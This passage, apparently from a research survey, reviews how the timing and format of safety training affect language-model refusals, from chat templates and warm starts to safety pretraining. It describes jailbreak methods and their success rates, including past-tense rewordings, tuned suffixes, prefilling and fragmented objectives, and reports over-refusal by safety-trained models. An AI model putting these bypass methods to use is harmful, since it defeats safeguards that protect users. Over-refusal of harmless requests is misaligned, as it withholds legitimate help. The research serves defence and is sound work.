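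| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing 20 tries per request inflates these rates, but a single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for 57% of the requests. If the tries had been independent, 20 of them would have worked for practically every request. They worked for 88%, so some requests failed under every rewording. The rate also depends on the judge, and GPT-4o's was 65% when Llama-3 70B judged the responses.

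R2D2 is the most telling case in the table. Its developers had trained it specifically against tuned suffixes, yet it was the easiest model to break by changing the tense. GPT-4o was also more vulnerable to tense changes than to suffixes tuned on another model, which succeeded 1% of the time. Developers had evidently blocked a known attack without blocking a related one that was equally simple.

The researchers offer two guesses about why the past tense works better than the future. Safety data may contain more hypothetical and future-tense requests, or models may treat historical questions as more innocent. They didn't test either guess. Treating historical questions as more innocent has some merit as a policy, since many of them are harmless. Many of the attacks counted as successes against the o1 models produced generic answers of little use to an attacker.

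The problem was easy to fix once identified. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on another 50 requests. They kept the refusals constant and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training mix.

| Share of refusals in the data | Past-tense ASR | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
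|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Late training can therefore teach a model to resist a style included in the training data, though here complete resistance came with a lot of over-refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether the model got any better at resisting a third, unanticipated style, which is the ability an intermediate stage would have to improve.

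### Newer models

Past-tense rewordings succeeded least often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more telltale words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured this dependence on words in the Qwen3.5 family by replacing particular words in harmful requests that the models had refused. Explicit refusals fell by 19.5 percentage points in the model with 2 billion parameters and by 7.6 points in the one with 27 billion, but on a set of harmful requests from the XSTest suite, the drop was larger in the bigger model (24.2 points against 17.8).

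When the models stopped refusing, they usually still did not give harmful help. Harmful content in the 27-billion-parameter model's answers to the first set rose by only 0.4 points. Counting missing refusals as successful attacks would badly overstate the danger here.

Another test used a persuasion technique in which the user makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found no significant rise in compliance on requests from public benchmarks. The largest increase was 4.0 points, for GPT-5 mini, while Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. The technique seemed to raise compliance only when the smaller request had no operational use. These models evidently respond to a request's content as well as its framing.

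Safety-tuned reasoning models do less well when the harmful aim is never stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of a harmful objective through a long text, which the model had to piece together. Two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused every request that appeared whole, but they were less reliable when it was fragmented. Safety training had also raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

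Longer inputs make unsafe text harder to detect, even without a puzzle. *LongGuard* (2026) tested six safety filters, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe passages they caught fell by an average of 41.3 percentage points as the surrounding conversation grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000. This failure has the same pattern as mismatched generalization, although the study tested filters rather than a chat model's own refusals.

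*AttentionSwitch* (2026) is the best counterexample to the idea that each attack style needs its own training examples. It selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. Trained on plainly worded harmful requests alone, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding handwritten disguises and tuned suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.58%. Over-refusal was about 10% either way. Perhaps the model already represented the disguised requests as harmful, as *Any-Depth Alignment* found for harmful answers in progress, and the defence only had to connect that representation to refusal. If so, covering many attack styles in the training data matters less than which parts of the model the training changes.

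### What happens when the chat template changes

Format includes the markers around a prompt as well as its wording. Llama-2-7B-Chat received its safety training in a chat template. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, gave it 400 direct harmful requests. With a minimal chat template, 2.75% of the requests succeeded, compared with 11.75% and 16.25% with two templates that lacked the chat markers. So some of the model's safety behaviour depended on the template before any further training.

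They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K arithmetic for six passes and tested every pairing of training and test templates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the three chat templates, averaged over three training runs. The Alpaca template adds a standard sentence introducing the instruction, and the safety prompt tells the model to be helpful and safe.

| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with minimal chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
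|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Minimal chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Each column holds the test template fixed, and the worst result in each comes from fine-tuning with that same template. Surprisingly, the last column shows that including the safety prompt during arithmetic training made it far less protective at test time. Adding the prompt only at test time kept ASR at 1.08%, and arithmetic accuracy fell only from 33.51% to 30.00%.

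A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to give a full, obliging answer after whatever text came before the arithmetic problems, including the safety prompt. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the effect is quite limited. Mismatched templates also aren't always safer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested with the minimal template, its attack success rate was 22.75% after fine-tuning with that same template and 36.25% after fine-tuning with the safety prompt. The narrower advice to keep the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and use it afterwards did hold up across models and datasets.

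These results also suggest that fine-tuning on GSM8K can damage refusals more than it first appeared to. The model fine-tuned and tested with minimal chat had an ASR of 0.26% on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, but 11.00% on the researchers' own set, which they deliberately built from categories of request where fine-tuned models tended to fail. A study could therefore find that safety survives later training, or that it doesn't, depending on its test set.

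Adding safety data only partly solved this problem. When Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe responses into the arithmetic training, ASR on the direct requests fell to 0.25% with minimal chat. They then wrote 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. The original model complied with 4% of these, compared with 22% after arithmetic training and 14% when the safety data was included. Adding the safety prompt only at test time brought the rate to 4%. The test is narrow because all 100 prompts end in variants of the same harmful request, but it is a clear example of safety data failing to cover an unfamiliar format.

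Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, extended the question to distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". They distilled already safety-trained students on harmless instructions, with or without chat markers, and always tested them in the chat template. Gemma-2-2B's attack success rate (ASR) on the SORRY-Bench suite rose from 16.04% to 19.18% after distillation without the markers and to 51.36% with them. Supervised fine-tuning with the markers also mostly left models less safe than fine-tuning without them, but on the HarmBench suite Gemma was safer after training with the markers (13.25% against 20.37%).

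Much of this may be because training in plain text had less effect of any kind on how the model behaves in chat. Gemma's score for following instructions rose only from 22.35 to 23.63 after training without chat markers, but reached 30.18 after training with them. Budathoki and colleagues reply that a Llama student distilled without markers was both less capable and less safe than one fine-tuned with them. But those two models differed in training method as well as template, so the comparison doesn't rule this explanation out.

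They also conclude that the student's template is the main driver of the damage. Their own figures suggest something else.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama, ASR on HarmBench | Gemma, ASR on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | | 12.18% | 16.04% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.81% | 19.18% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.44% | 16.90% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75% | 51.36% |

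Giving the chat template to the student alone raised ASR by one or two points. ASR rose sharply only when both models used the same format. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that receives the prompt in a different format, so the student's refusal behaviour would also change less.

Two laboratories studying training stages could find very different durability for the same safety behaviour because one did its later fine-tuning in plain text. Neither of these template studies varied the format of the original safety training, so using them to decide whether safety data in midtraining should carry chat markers would be an extrapolation.

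### The wording of refusals

Answers also have formats, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) collects cases in which current models chose the wrong kind of response because of superficial features of the prompt. In one, a Claude Sonnet model refused a harmless question about buying PHP code. The paper attributes the refusal to the prompt's financial vocabulary but acknowledges that the triggering features aren't directly observable.

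*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested one possible source of such mistakes, the stock refusal sentence that safety datasets often pair with an explanation. When the researchers replaced that sentence with 15 differently worded ones and left the explanations unchanged, the trained models complied more often with requests that merely sounded harmful. Training on the explanations alone worked better still. Uniform wording therefore causes some false refusals, but varying it doesn't eliminate them.

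### Learning many tasks first

If a model learns format instead of what makes a request harmful, one remedy is to address format before safety training starts. The idea comes from work on capabilities.

Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, introduced pre-finetuning, a stage of supervised training on many tasks between pretraining and the task of interest. They used 46 datasets with about 4.8 million examples, covering classification, summarization, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. Each training step mixed examples from up to 64 sampled tasks, so that no single task set the direction. They also rescaled the loss of each example $i$:

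$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\log n(i)}$$

Here $n(i)$ is the number of options the model chooses among. A model that gives every option equal probability has a loss of $\log n$, which is about 0.69 for a yes-or-no question and 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Dividing by $\log n(i)$ makes both losses equal 1, so the task with the larger vocabulary no longer dominates.

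After this stage, the language model RoBERTa-Base scored 87.8% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 78.7% without it. RTE was among the pre-finetuning tasks, so some gain is unsurprising. Gains were usually smaller on tasks not used in pre-finetuning. RoBERTa-Base rose from 84.2% to 85.8% at spotting partisan news, and its score on grammatical parsing fell slightly. Another model, BART, dropped from 84.1% to 75.9% on the commonsense test HellaSwag, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

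Aghajanyan and colleagues found that pre-finetuning on too few tasks made models worse. It helped only above roughly 15 tasks, and the benefit then grew with the number of tasks. An intermediate stage made of one kind of safety record might therefore do harm where a varied one would help. This is an inference from capability tests on small models of an older type. The researchers didn't measure safety, and they didn't give their comparison models an equivalent amount of extra training.

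### Learning the format first

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter mT5 model on RTE, where every answer is "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to general trivia questions were also "True" or "False". They call this format specialization.

To see when it happens, they made a second copy of the dataset with the labels shuffled. That copy keeps the form of the answers and destroys any connection with the questions, so training on it can teach only the form. They then compared the direction in which each dataset pushed the model's parameters:

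$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{format}} \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient from the real data and $g_{\text{format}}$ is the gradient from the shuffled data. At the first step the cosine between them was close to 1, so the model was learning almost nothing from the real data except its format. By step 400 the cosine had dropped to about 0.2.

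Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The first freezes the model's parameters and trains only a "soft prompt", a short run of numerical vectors placed before the input. Because format is learned first, the soft prompt absorbs most of it. The second stage freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached. The user removes the prompt for tasks in other formats.

| Training on RTE | RTE accuracy | Trivia questions correct | Average over eight other tasks |
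|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 17.58% | 17.52 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.06% | 0.15% | 15.43 |
| ProMoT | 92.78% | 17.64% | 20.10 |

The average understates how much standard fine-tuning hurt performance, because one of the eight tasks shares RTE's format and improved by 27 points. Six of the others fell to nearly zero. The remedy depended on training the soft prompt and the model one after the other. When Wang and colleagues trained them together, trivia accuracy was 0.75%.

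The ProMoT result is good evidence that teaching format first can protect a model's other abilities, but the experiments didn't measure safety, and the analogy to safety training has a weak point. ProMoT works because the user can remove the soft prompt that learned the format. In safety training, the quickest thing to learn may be "refuse when the prompt looks like this", and a soft prompt could learn that whole rule. Removing it would then remove the protection. A safety version would need a first stage on harmless conversations that teaches the form of an assistant's answer and nothing about when to refuse.

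### Warm starts before safety reinforcement learning

The closest thing to a direct safety test of warmups comes from work on reasoning models. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct to reason about a request before answering. Most of the training was reinforcement learning, but a short supervised stage came first. That stage made three passes, at a low learning rate, over 1,000 harmful prompts with about 3,600 reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1. The traces were meant to show the model how to lay out its reasoning and what sort of considerations to raise, so they didn't have to be perfectly safe.

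The reward in the next stage shows why some preparation is useful:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \times \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_n & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

The format term $r_f$ is 1 if the answer has its reasoning markers in order and 0 otherwise. The safety term $r_s$ is 1 when a moderation program finds little harm in the answer, and falls as the harm rises. The term $r_n$ scores helpfulness. The algorithm samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If an unprepared model gets the markers right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers score zero, in which case the model learns nothing from that prompt.

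Too much preparation also leaves the model little to learn from, because once it has settled on one way of answering, all eight answers earn about the same reward. Kim and colleagues compared their light warm start with a heavier one that used six passes and a learning rate more than three times as high. After the same reinforcement learning, the lightly prepared models gave a better trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The researchers attribute this to more varied answers, particularly on harmless prompts.

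They measured safety directly, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench under four automated attacks, and measured over-refusal with XSTest. However, they changed the number of passes and the learning rate together, and they compared a light warm start with a heavy one but included no model that skipped the stage. The warm start also used only harmful prompts, many paired with refusals, so it taught safety along with format. Running the same stage on harmless reasoning problems would separate the two.

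The warm start made the format available for training, but the model's resistance to attack seems to have come mainly from the reinforcement learning rather than from keeping to the format. Kim and colleagues compared their method with further supervised training on the same prompts, starting from the same warm start. Under attack with tuned suffixes, the model trained by reinforcement learning closed its reasoning properly in only 68.65% of answers, compared with 91.85% for the supervised model. Yet it defeated a larger share of attacks both when the format held (92.79% against 82.73%) and when it broke (83.82% against 78.90%).

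*SAVeR²* (2026) compared training with and without a warm start on another 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The warm start gave higher rewards at each of three checkpoints during reinforcement learning, and the gap appeared early. Reward during training is weak evidence of resistance to unseen attacks, because it is measured with the same prompts and scoring rules used to train the model.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a similar split between training stages in robot planning tasks. Supervised training reduced format errors to 0% for two models across all four task domains, and later reinforcement learning improved compliance with safety constraints. In that paper, "safety" means that a plan breaks no physical or procedural rule, which is quite different from refusing a disguised request.

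*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the safety gains from supervised fine-tuning of reasoning models depended heavily on the dataset and often came with worse reasoning. This is another reason to keep a supervised warm start light, though the paper studied supervised tuning as the safety method itself rather than as preparation for later training.

### Documents before or after instruction tuning

A warmup on conversations could also come before alignment documents, so that the model learns how an assistant answers before it trains on descriptions of how assistants should behave. Two side experiments in Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, are closely related to this idea. They use an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others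 on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then trained on cases where both policies give the same answer and tested on cases where they differ.

Most of the study used practice answers in one fixed format, which might have limited what the model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues therefore wrote ten answer templates for each prompt style and retrained models based on Gemma 3 12B. They saw no major difference in the documents' effect. The kind of format specialization that ruined mT5's trivia answers evidently wasn't masking a large effect, at least in a task where every answer is an assignment of crews.

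The other experiment moved the documents. One set of models read them before 100 million tokens of instruction tuning, and another read them after 90 million of those tokens, with 10 million still to come. For a third set, the researchers trained two copies of the base model separately, one on instructions and one on documents, and added both changes to the original parameters:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{instructions}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}}$$

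The documents, instruction data and later practice were the same throughout, so the design isolates the effect of order far better than most of the safety experiments do. Baines and colleagues recorded the choice of crew, and they plot the results without concluding which order works best. Nobody in these studies has run the equivalent test with refusals, which would give two models the same safety fine-tuning, one after a format warmup and the other after an equal amount of plain text.

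## Safety data during pretraining and the effect of its timing

A model learns most of what it knows about fraud, weapons or hatred during pretraining, because web text contains a lot of such material. A developer who finds a harmful page in the training data can delete it, rewrite it, or leave it in with a warning attached. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined these approaches to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They argue that safety fine-tuning only suppresses what a model learned in pretraining, so safety has to begin in pretraining.

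### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Two classifiers scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers kept the higher score to miss as little harmful content as possible. A language model then rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten pages total about 100 billion tokens, in styles such as podcasts and classroom lectures.

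The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, which might make the refusals depend less on one format. They also had a model turn the dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethics of the subject.

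The warning is a special token, or tag, that the researchers inserted at random positions in harmful text, up to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. The model trains on the tags like any other token during pretraining, so it learns to expect one when a text turns harmful.

SafeBeam uses that expectation while the model writes an answer. It is a version of beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, extends each by one token and retains the most probable results. For a partial answer $y$ and a possible next token $t$, SafeBeam computes two quantities:

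$$\log p(yt) = \log p(y) + \log f(t \mid y), \qquad r(yt) = f(\tau \mid yt)$$

Here $f$ is the model's next-token probability and $\tau$ is the tag, so $r$ is the probability that the tag would come next. SafeBeam drops the half of the candidates with the highest $r$ and keeps the most probable of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 20%, 12%, 3% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, however fluent they are. It drops half the candidates even when all of them are harmless, and keeps half even when all of them are harmful. It also has to run the model on every candidate to find $r$, which slows text generation.

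Maini and colleagues added these measures one at a time. They then gave each model instruction tuning that included safety data, and afterwards trained it on GSM8K arithmetic.

| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
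| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before instruction tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Maini and colleagues describe the ASR of all the models as close to zero after instruction tuning. But they also say fine-tuning on GSM8K nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's ASR, which would put it at about 10% before that fine-tuning.

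Their claim that moral education produced the largest gain doesn't fit the table either. It lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. The contributions might also differ if the measures were added in another order.

To show that tags belong in pretraining, the paper compares the full recipe (about 8%) with a model that saw tags only during instruction tuning (about 30%). The second model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral education. The 20.0% reached without tags is a fairer baseline for measuring their effect. The remaining improvement of about 12 points comes from the tags and a different decoding method together.

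### What SafeLM refuses

Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that touch on sensitive topics. Other groups have since tested the released model and found more over-refusal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal of 33.2% for SafeLM and 13.6 to 17.2% for their own small models. When they applied their own instruction tuning to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3%, but the attack success rate rose. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from a general tendency to refuse, which resulted from its later training as much as from its pretraining data.

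Li and colleagues report in *Beyond Safe Data* that SafeLM refused to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. In their tests, prefilled answers and tuned suffixes still easily bypassed its safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate exceeded 75%, and it still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam.

### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

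SafeLM was trained on safety data from the first token. Sam and colleagues, a group that includes most of SafeLM's researchers, tested whether starting later would work better. They trained three models of the same size as SafeLM, reusing its data, and introduced the safety data at the start of the 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, or after 60%. The two delayed models trained only on safe pages until then. A fourth model trained only on safe pages throughout.

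They tested each model as a base model, after instruction tuning with some safety data, and after one more pass of training on GSM8K. For ordinary decoding they used top-k sampling, which draws each token at random from the ten most probable, favouring the more probable ones. They also attacked the models with suffixes tuned separately for each model. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

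| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20–60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20–60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | 0–20% | 0% |
| Tuned suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues' charts of the rates have scales that run to 35% for base models, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after GSM8K training. The instruction-tuned models therefore differed by a few percentage points at most, and the starting point mattered much more after GSM8K training. According to the caption of the GSM8K chart, starting at 0% or 20% worked best under ordinary decoding, while the text says that roughly 20% was best.

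Delaying the interventions often helped under ordinary decoding. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from training on general, safe text first. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually better, plausibly because the method depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and an earlier start gives it more training on that task.

The suffix results don't follow either pattern. Timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding, but with SafeBeam the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. They tuned each suffix for 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", without trying to lower the probability of the tag. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could optimize for both, so the test probably overstates how well SafeBeam resists attack at every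 starting point.

On 300 ordinary requests from the Alpaca set, models given safety data earlier in pretraining complied slightly more often under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they did respond. Alpaca contains few requests that sound dangerous, so this is an easy test of over-refusal, and SafeLM's results on harder sets are a reason for caution.

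Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to distinguish safe web text from harmful text. The probes worked best on models trained with tags from the start, but those models were usually not the safest under ordinary decoding. SafeBeam may help by making a model's internal representations affect its output.

The paper has two versions, which differ in how they interpret these results. According to the January 2026 abstract, earlier interventions generally give more robust models. In the February abstract, the preferred start is after 20–60% of pretraining for ordinary decoding and immediately for SafeBeam. The February interpretation fits the results better, and the January version already contained the evidence for it. The description of the suffix results in the January introduction only works if a start at 60% counts as "early".

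### Timing or quantity

Starting immediately also gives a model the most safety text, so the benefit could come from quantity rather than timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity. The results under ordinary decoding give this some support, since the model with the most safety text was often not the safest. The SafeBeam results support it much less, because the model with the most tagged text usually did best, as quantity alone would predict.

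Two further models would help to separate the explanations. One would start the safety data at 0% and return to safe pages after 240 billion tokens, so that it saw as much safety text as the 60% model. The other would start at 60% with safety text at two and a half times the density, to match the amount seen by the 0% model. Nobody has trained either, probably because each full run took 32 H100 processors six or seven days.

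The comparison with "never" has a different weakness, in that it probably overstates the gain over standard pretraining. The "never" model was trained only on safe pages, which is unusual, and Maini and colleagues found that this kind of filtering made a model less safe than ordinary web text did (43.8% against 38.8%).

### Filtering and its costs

Maini and colleagues propose that removing harmful text can make a model less safe because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and three co-authors, offers some support. They pretrained small models on mixtures of clean web text and posts from the forum 4chan. When the mixture included some toxic text, the models represented toxicity more distinctly, and a later intervention on their internal states could reduce toxic output with less damage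 to their other abilities. The study was about toxic language, however, and a model that is easy to steer away from insults might still explain how to commit fraud.

Filtering has worked much better when the aim is to keep particular knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

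These findings are compatible because they concern different failures. An attacker who wants to build a pathogen needs facts that a small model may not have, and deleting a narrow body of text from the training data can withhold them. Getting a threatening letter requires only a model willing to write one. Deleting every unpleasant page would leave the model able to write the letter, but with less experience of what makes the request harmful.

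A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li and colleagues showed this using invented drugs and their effects. They treated it as safe to tell a user that a particular drug causes heart failure, because a patient may need to know about side effects, but harmful to name a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure. They trained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the data, then taught all of them to refuse the harmful questions.

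A model pretrained without any harmful examples still gave harmful answers to 30.60% of questions when the researchers wrote the first token of its reply, and to 43.20% after harmless fine-tuning. It had evidently learned to reverse the safe statements. When the researchers instead rewrote the harmful examples with a warning, the rates were higher, at 43.00% and 62.00%, perhaps because the rewritten text still contained some of the information. Deleting all mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero, but general accuracy fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

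Accuracy fell partly because the score, as Li and colleagues describe it, includes questions about which drugs have dangerous effects, and the strictest filter had removed exactly those facts. So the experiment establishes that a model can infer harmful answers from safe text, but how much useful knowledge a real filter would destroy depends on how often people need the deleted facts for ordinary purposes.

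### Safety verdicts inside the text

Li and colleagues conclude that models should learn to monitor text as well as learn from cleaner text. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each document into segments of at most 100 words. A small safety classifier classifies every segment, and the researchers insert its verdict after the segment. An unsafe verdict names the kind of harm and ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. The verdicts always apply to the text just before them, whereas SafeLM's tags fall at random positions and may come before the harmful words. The verdicts also work with ordinary decoding.

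The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Li and colleagues then added verdicts to the instruction data in the same way. They also tested each stage without the other, which makes this one of the clearest designs in the area. The table gives the share of attacks that produced harmful content. Prefilling attacks started the model's reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

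| Where the verdicts appear | Prefilling | Tuned suffixes, DirectHarm4 | Tuned suffixes, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.24% | 21.19% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 22.37% | 60.15% |
| Instruction tuning only | 17.68% | 4.89% | 7.41% |
| Both | 7.47% | 2.89% | 1.56% |

Including verdicts in pretraining gave no protection against these attacks unless instruction tuning also reinforced them, and on AdvBench the model that had them only in pretraining did considerably worse than the untreated one. Most of the protection came from instruction tuning. But adding verdicts in pretraining more than halved the prefilling attacks that still succeeded after instruction tuning, a substantial gain over an already strong defence.

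The gain seems to come from better judgement as well as a stronger habit. The model trained on verdicts in both stages recognized 91.22% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.35% for the model trained on them only in instruction tuning, but it also raised a few more false alarms. In tests of models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, larger late-trained models judged responses better than smaller ones, and the gap narrowed but did not close. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need verdicts only in a later portion of pretraining, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments show that including verdicts in pretraining can help, but not when in pretraining they need to be included.

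Whether the safety behaviour survives later training is harder to judge. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, but Li and colleagues had mixed about 30 of its earlier instruction examples into the arithmetic data. At test time, they also added a token that prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without these two measures, ASR was 20.75% after GSM8K and 79.50% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers could use both measures, but nobody can impose them on people who download the model, so the 0% result shouldn't be compared with SafeLM's 8.4%.

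### An assistant that comments from the first token

Minder and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of timing from that of quantity. They assume that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, meaning speakers with consistent values, and that later training selects some mixture of them as the assistant. Their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, adds comments from the intended assistant to the pretraining text. Another model generates each comment, a short first-person response to part of a document, based on a constitution, which is a written list of values. A special token marks each comment as the assistant's.

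About a tenth of the documents received comments. By token count, half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. The main models have 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained with comments throughout, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. Midtraining here means the final part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. All then had the same instruction tuning, on data that the same generator wrote in the assistant's voice.

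To match the quantity, the researchers gave the midtraining model each annotated document twice. The model trained on the plain document during ordinary pretraining, then received it again in midtraining and trained only on the comment. Both models therefore computed a loss on the same tokens, which no experiment on SafeLM's data had achieved.

The effect of timing depended on the test. In eight tests of harmful requests and disguised attacks, every model trained with comments did better than ordinary and filtered models, and adding comments only in midtraining worked as well as including them from the start, or slightly better. In unfamiliar dilemmas, where the model chooses between two actions and one is risky, models with comments from the start did 19 points better than models with comments only in midtraining and 18 points better than ordinary models, so the late comments had no benefit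 on this test. Models with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

The advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. On a hard set of questions about the constitution, it grew from about 7 points at the smaller size to about 14 at the larger. Two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, especially as parameters and tokens changed together and each model had one training run, but a small experiment could evidently miss an effect of this kind.

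Even with the tokens matched, the early and late models differ in more than timing, because the early model learns a document and its comment together and the late one learns them separately. This may matter, since in an experiment with the smaller models, the researchers kept the comments throughout pretraining but stopped the model from learning the harmful documents themselves. The model's score on the constitution questions fell close to that of an ordinary model. Late comments might work better if the model also trained on the surrounding document in midtraining, though it would then see that text twice.

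The special benefit of the early comments on the dilemmas also depended on later training that matched them. It disappeared when the instruction data kept its original answers instead of answers in the assistant's voice. This resembles the result with safety verdicts, where pretraining had no effect by itself. Still, the model retained some specific content from the early comments. Minder and colleagues took five articles of the constitution and, for each in turn, removed every instruction example that cited it. On prompts that called for the missing article, the early-comment model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did.

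The value scores come from the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Like the scenarios of Tice and colleagues, these scores test written choices rather than behaviour.

Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry education examples. The models with early comments scored lower on values than before but kept their lead. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models, and early comments made no clear difference. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including those with ordinary pretraining.

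This result seems to conflict with SafeLM's, whose refusals survived fine-tuning on GSM8K much better than an ordinary model's. The difference may arise because SafeLM's pretraining data contained actual refusals, while the assistant's comments only reflect on a document. The fine-tuning data may also explain it, since chemistry lessons could disturb refusals more than arithmetic does. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on both kinds of data would show which explanation is right. Until then, a developer who controls the later training can mix a few thousand safety examples into it, which is cheaper than a new pretraining run.

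## Training safety and general reasoning together in midtraining

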